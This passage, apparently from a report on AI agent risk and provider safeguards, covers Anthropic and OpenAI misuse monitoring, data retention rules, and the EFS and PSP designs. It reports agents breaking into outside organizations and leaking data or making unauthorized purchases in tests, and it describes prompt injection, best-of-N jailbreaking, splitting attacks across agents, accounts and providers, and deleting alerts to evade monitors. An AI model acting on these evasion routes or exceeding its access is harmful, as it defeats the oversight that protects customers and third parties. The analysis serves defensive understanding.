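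The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can't be used to estimate how often customers' agents will break into other companies, because the conditions differ. Anthropic had assigned the models a hacking task and switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for released models, which it says would have blocked the attacks. Customers' agents usually have more ordinary tasks, but they also have real credentials and may work for much longer. The incidents still show that an agent can cause real damage while doing its assigned task if the people running it are wrong about what it can reach.

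OpenAI's workplace tests are closer to a customer's situation. They put agents in simulated email, browsing, sales and project management programs, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did 3.4% of the time. When OpenAI added a policy requiring agents to ask for confirmation before certain actions, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%.

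Confirmation helped most with purchases, where it reduced Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It did not measurably reduce Astra's data leaks, which went from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these percentages don't show how often mistakes happen in ordinary work. The results suggest that a company should test a control on the model and action it is meant to cover.

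### Who is responsible for which control

No single company controls everything that could have stopped the leak in the invoice example.

| Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|
| Training the model to resist planted instructions | The developer |
| Checking incoming text and outgoing actions | The developer in its own products, the cloud platform if it offers a filter, and otherwise whoever builds the agent |
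| Keeping one cloud customer's systems separate from another's | The cloud platform |
| Choosing which files, accounts and tools the agent can use | The customer, within the choices that the platform or vendor offers |
| Requiring approval for payments and outside messages | The customer, or the vendor through its default settings |
| Protecting the tokens that connect the agent to other software | Whoever stores them, often a vendor |
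| Checking logs of what the agent did | The customer, if the platform or vendor provides them |

Anthropic runs its probes in many of its products and offers the action classifier in some. Some customers may not realize that their own agent can lack a safeguard they read about. If Calder Bank builds its invoice agent on Amazon Bedrock, it has to find out which of these safeguards it gets and replace any that are missing.

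Platforms can provide some of the missing controls. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft offers a filter called Prompt Shields and uses "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the model's input. Microsoft also developed FIDES, which tracks where information comes from and applies fixed rules to what the agent may do with it. Such a rule could stop the invoice agent from emailing internal contracts after reading a supplier's note, even if the model accepted the note as genuine. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust and which actions to forbid.

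The customer mostly has to make these decisions, because a developer can't know whether a particular bank's invoice agent needs the contract archive. A small company that bought the agent as a finished product may not know either, so the vendor's default permissions matter a great deal.

Responsibility for noticing an incident is even less clear. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to find out whether their logs would distinguish an agent's attack from routine automated traffic, and who would review them. It also suggests contracts that require model providers, testing companies and platforms to report incidents that start in their systems and reach the customer's. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI traced the July intrusion to its own tests. But the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, although the earliest incident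 dated from April. A contractual duty to report would help a company only if it had a contract with whoever ran the agent, and the victims of a misdirected test may have none.

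## Vetting, monitoring and data retention

A provider's first control is deciding who may have an account. Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, though resellers can still buy false identities. Ownership is harder to check. Anthropic, for example, refuses the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A provider with this rule can easily recognize a subsidiary that uses its parent's name, but not a shell company like the one behind MiniMax's relay. Relays also weaken regional bans, because they hide where a request came from.

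Providers look more closely at customers that want something riskier than an ordinary account. OpenAI must approve a customer before it stops storing that customer's prompts, and the customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. Customers that want to keep their data in the United Arab Emirates need separate approval.

The strictest checks apply to the models most capable of hacking. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing for selected organizations, and OpenAI also has a restricted programme, Daybreak. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Any business can buy Fable, but only approved customers can use Mythos, whose safeguards are designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

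Vetting matters more for Mythos than for Fable because an intruder who steals an approved partner's credentials may get answers that Fable's safeguards would block. Approving an organization also doesn't settle which of its people should have access. In the Mythos Preview case, one of the unauthorized users was a contractor who already had permission to use some of Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 suspension

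In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, reportedly in an unpublished letter, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, apparently because it could not check users' nationality. It restored access on July 1, after the government lifted the restriction.

The letter was not public, so outsiders can't check what reasons it gave. Anthropic's decision to disable the models for everyone is easier to explain, because its business accounts identify companies, and a company's staff can have many nationalities. When Calder Bank's application server sends a request, the key identifies the bank, but not which loan officer asked the question or that officer's nationality. If a vendor sends the request, Anthropic may not even know which company the user works for.

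To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would probably have had to ask every customer to sort its staff by nationality, and trust the results. Most customers could not have done this in a few days, though a few large employers might have, particularly defence contractors that already check nationality for export rules.

An ordinary regional ban is easier to apply because a provider can check once, when a company opens an account, whether the company is in an excluded country or has an excluded owner. The June order depended on a fact about each user that providers don't normally collect. The suspension is therefore weak evidence against company checks, but a good reason to doubt that a provider could enforce a rule about individuals at short notice.

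### Keys, spending limits and classifiers

A customer with an account can limit what each key can do. Both developers let customers divide an account into parts, which Anthropic calls workspaces and OpenAI calls projects. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how to set different storage rules for different workspaces. If Calder Bank gives its loan assistant and its invoice agent separate keys, it can cancel one without stopping the other.

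Spending limits reduce the financial cost of a stolen key. If the bank normally spends $2,000 a day and sets a limit of $2,500, a thief can add about $500 a day to the bill. But $500 pays for many requests, and someone who wants help breaking into one company may need far fewer. A thief who uses the key more heavily could reach the limit by mid-morning, leaving the loan officers without their assistant.

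A request with a valid key must still pass the provider's classifiers, which are models trained to recognize dangerous requests. The provider can use them to refuse a request or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, even from customers whose prompts it does not store.

Classifiers have trouble with requests that are dangerous from one person and routine from another, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. A restricted programme can help because the provider already knows that the customer defends networks. But a small firm that suffers its first break-in probably isn't in such a programme, and it may need help that evening.

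### Attacks spread over many requests

A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Network engineers ask all of these questions, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

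Suppose that each month, 2% of honest users ask about a software flaw, 2% about remote access and 2% about detection tools, and that these choices are independent. A system that flags users who ask any of these questions would flag about 59,000 in a million honest users. A system that flags only users who ask all three would flag eight in a million, though the real number would be higher because security staff often ask all three. The second system has to keep some record of earlier conversations.

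Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A classifier with no memory of earlier prompts might let only three of the 300 through. Anyone following the whole series would recognize the attack long before the end.

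Agents can divide a task further. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An agent that receives only one part may be unable to recognize the purpose of the whole.

Storing requests helps a provider recognize an attack only if it can link the requests involved. If an attacker asks Claude about a software flaw and ChatGPT about remote access, each company has a record of only half of the pattern. Splitting the requests across several accounts at one provider has a similar effect unless the provider can link the accounts.

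### Most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are malicious, and the system detects 99% of those but flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions. It will catch about 10 malicious sessions and wrongly flag about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

If m is the share of sessions that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is md / (md + (1 − m)f).

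| Malicious sessions in a million | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |

A better detection rate would hardly change the first row, since the system already finds nearly every attack. A lower false alarm rate helps a lot, and so does looking only at a group where attacks are more common, as in the last row. Vetting and monitoring can support each other in this way, because a provider that knows which accounts are new or have unusual owners can examine those more closely.

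These numbers are invented, and there is little published evidence to replace them. Anthropic has reported a false alarm rate below 0.1% for its classifier against distillation, but that classifier does a different job. The two systems that now look for patterns across requests are Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives.

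A provider could measure the false alarm rate by having people check a sample of alarms. Measuring the detection rate is harder, because nobody has a list of the attacks the system missed. The provider could hire testers to carry out mock attacks and count how many the system catches, though real attackers may behave differently.

Someone has to check the alarms. If each takes 15 minutes, checking the roughly 1,010 alarms in the first row would take about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to find ten malicious sessions. Checking them properly also requires reading what users wrote, which many customers objected to in 2026.

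### The 30-day rule and its critics

Providers already stored most business customers' requests for a limited time. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Companies with strict confidentiality duties could apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider checks each request and does not store it afterwards.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and began requiring all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform. By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data.

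Under the rule, who held the data depended on how the customer accessed the model. If Calder Bank used Fable directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would keep the borrower's loan file for 30 days. If the bank used Amazon Bedrock, AWS would keep the file, and its staff might review it. Either way, the rule would create a new copy of a confidential document. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

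According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers generally accepted the security argument, but many could not easily use the models. A company that lets another business hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and these might exclude even a careful, well-trained reviewer at Anthropic.

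Some customers refused to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not apply the data retention rule to its latest Opus model, so a bank that wanted to avoid the rule could use that model instead.

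Anthropic warned in its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would not adopt one.

### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP). The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated systems scan this material for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

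OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the data itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The Next Web reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to attract customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks.

OpenAI's promise has more exceptions than the announcement suggests. Its developer documentation allows the company to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) on particular models from particular customers after written notice. OpenAI can then store their conversations in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. In cases of severe risk, it can use a stricter arrangement, Safety Retention, which lets staff read conversations that its classifiers have flagged. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review.

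Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover every OpenAI service. The documentation lists the interfaces for agents, stored conversations and uploaded files as ineligible. If an agent sends data to another company's software, that company's storage rules apply. Calder Bank could have a ZDR agreement for its loan assistant and still leave copies of a loan file in several places.

### Anthropic's change of course

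In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a group of security chiefs at the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that the customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, so the design may suit smaller companies less well.

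Anthropic still requires 30 days of storage under EFS, but Calder Bank can now keep the loan file in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan for cyberattacks, attempts to develop biological weapons, and signs of stolen credentials. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a bank that wants all three has to select each one.

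A test version became available in late November. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the software would occasionally run 15-minute scans of the stored data, according to Business Standard. Anthropic also gets an alert when the software finds something, but cannot see the related conversations.

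| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some services | The customer | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the automated review reads | Prompts and answers from up to 30 days | Prompts and answers across related conversations | Prompts and answers in a moving window of unstated length |
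| Who receives an alert | The provider | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer; Anthropic also gets an alert without the conversations |
| Which people may read the conversations | The customer's staff and the provider's approved reviewers | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares them | The customer's staff |

Anthropic and OpenAI initially differed on who should investigate. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who said in August that Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's division of work.

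Anthropic also accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring. In June, it had argued that it needed stored data to detect sophisticated attacks, but from September it let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for their own internal work until EFS was ready. Real-time classifiers still checked each request, although they could not do the job for which Anthropic had introduced the 30-day rule. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies posed little risk, but attackers could still steal and use those companies' keys.

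### What "private" means in these systems

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* overstates the privacy of EFS when it says customers get "complete privacy", the same as under a ZDR policy. Under ZDR, nobody stores the loan file after the model has answered, while under EFS the bank has to keep it for 30 days and let software supplied by Anthropic read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* similarly criticizes both companies, because a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't rule out access by the company's software.

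Even if the monitoring software works as promised, an intruder could steal the copy from the bank, or a court could demand it. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its ZDR customers because it had never held their data. A bank that uses EFS does hold the data, and neither company addressed in its announcement whether someone suing the AI company could get logs that a customer stores.

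OpenAI wants to go further with private inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. OpenAI invited a few customers to test it in late November. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participants, the price or a launch date, so it is too early to say who would hold the keys, what an automated review would scan, or who would receive an alert.

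Private inference and misuse monitoring may be compatible. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI conference talk, Tetali argues that encryption and hardware checks can support both strong safeguards and privacy. A classifier could run inside the protected hardware and send out only the category of an alert. But if the classifier made a mistake, OpenAI's staff could not read the conversation to find out why.

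### Dishonest, hacked and careless customers

EFS works best when an honest customer has a dishonest user. If the company itself is the attacker, the alert goes to the people misusing the model and may help them work out how to avoid the next one. They also control the stored records, and Anthropic's September announcement doesn't explain how its software would detect that a customer had deleted or altered some before a scan.

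Other controls reduce this risk. The real-time classifiers scan each request before it reaches the customer's storage, and Anthropic's own alert may give it a reason to suspend the account. A company must also be eligible for EFS, so a reseller with thousands of false accounts would not normally get it. The risk is greater when a vendor passes the arrangement on to its own customers, because Anthropic may then know little about the company using the model. Anthropic allows this for ZDR in certain products.

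OpenAI's announcement is clearer about who acts against a dishonest customer. OpenAI decides whether an alert calls for enforcement, and the customer can appeal by sharing the conversation. To read the conversations without the customer's consent, OpenAI can move the customer to Safety Retention, but it has to give written notice first. A dishonest customer would then know that OpenAI suspected it, and could switch providers before OpenAI had read anything.

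If an outsider has hacked the customer, the result depends on what they stole. Suppose a thief has only the API key for Calder Bank's loan assistant. The thief can send requests but can't open the bank's cloud storage, so the monitoring improves on ZDR because it can compare the strange requests with a month of ordinary loan summaries and alert the bank.

An intruder who controls the bank's cloud account is much harder to deal with. According to Help Net Security, the customer's security team collects each alert, called a Safety Case, from its cloud storage or through an API. The intruder might be able to delete the alert before anyone reads it, and could also copy 30 days of prompts and answers. The bank can reduce the danger by sending alerts to a separate security system as soon as they appear. Anthropic's copy of the alert is a useful backup if someone at Anthropic contacts the bank through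 a channel the intruder doesn't control.

Attackers who spread an attack over a long period may avoid an alert altogether. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not said how long its monitoring window is, so it is difficult to judge how far apart the parts of an attack would have to be. The longest that customers have to store data is 30 days. Even a scan of everything in storage could therefore miss an attacker who asks about a software flaw in January and remote access in March, unless the January request had already raised an alert.

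The customer may also receive an alert and do nothing. If Calder Bank had a million sessions a year and the error rates in the first row of the table, its staff would get about 20 alarms a week, but a real one only about every five weeks. An employee who has just closed 100 false alarms may not read the next one very carefully. A Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, so the employee has to find the stored conversation to learn what happened. A large bank can assign people to this work, but a small software company may have nobody to do it.

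Anthropic leaves the response to the customer, and its September announcement sets no deadline. Since Anthropic can't read the conversations, it can't tell directly whether the bank investigated a false alarm and closed it or ignored a real attack. It could ask the customer to confirm that someone had investigated, but a dishonest or careless customer could say so without checking.

A provider can still learn something by counting each user's alarms. In the first row of the table, one alarm means a 1% chance of a real attack. If the same user sets off a second alarm, the chance rises to about 91%, assuming that an attacker would be malicious in both sessions and that the system's errors are independent. That might justify suspending the user without reading their sessions. But the errors often aren't independent, because a company that tests other firms' networks could legitimately set off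 the same alarm every day.
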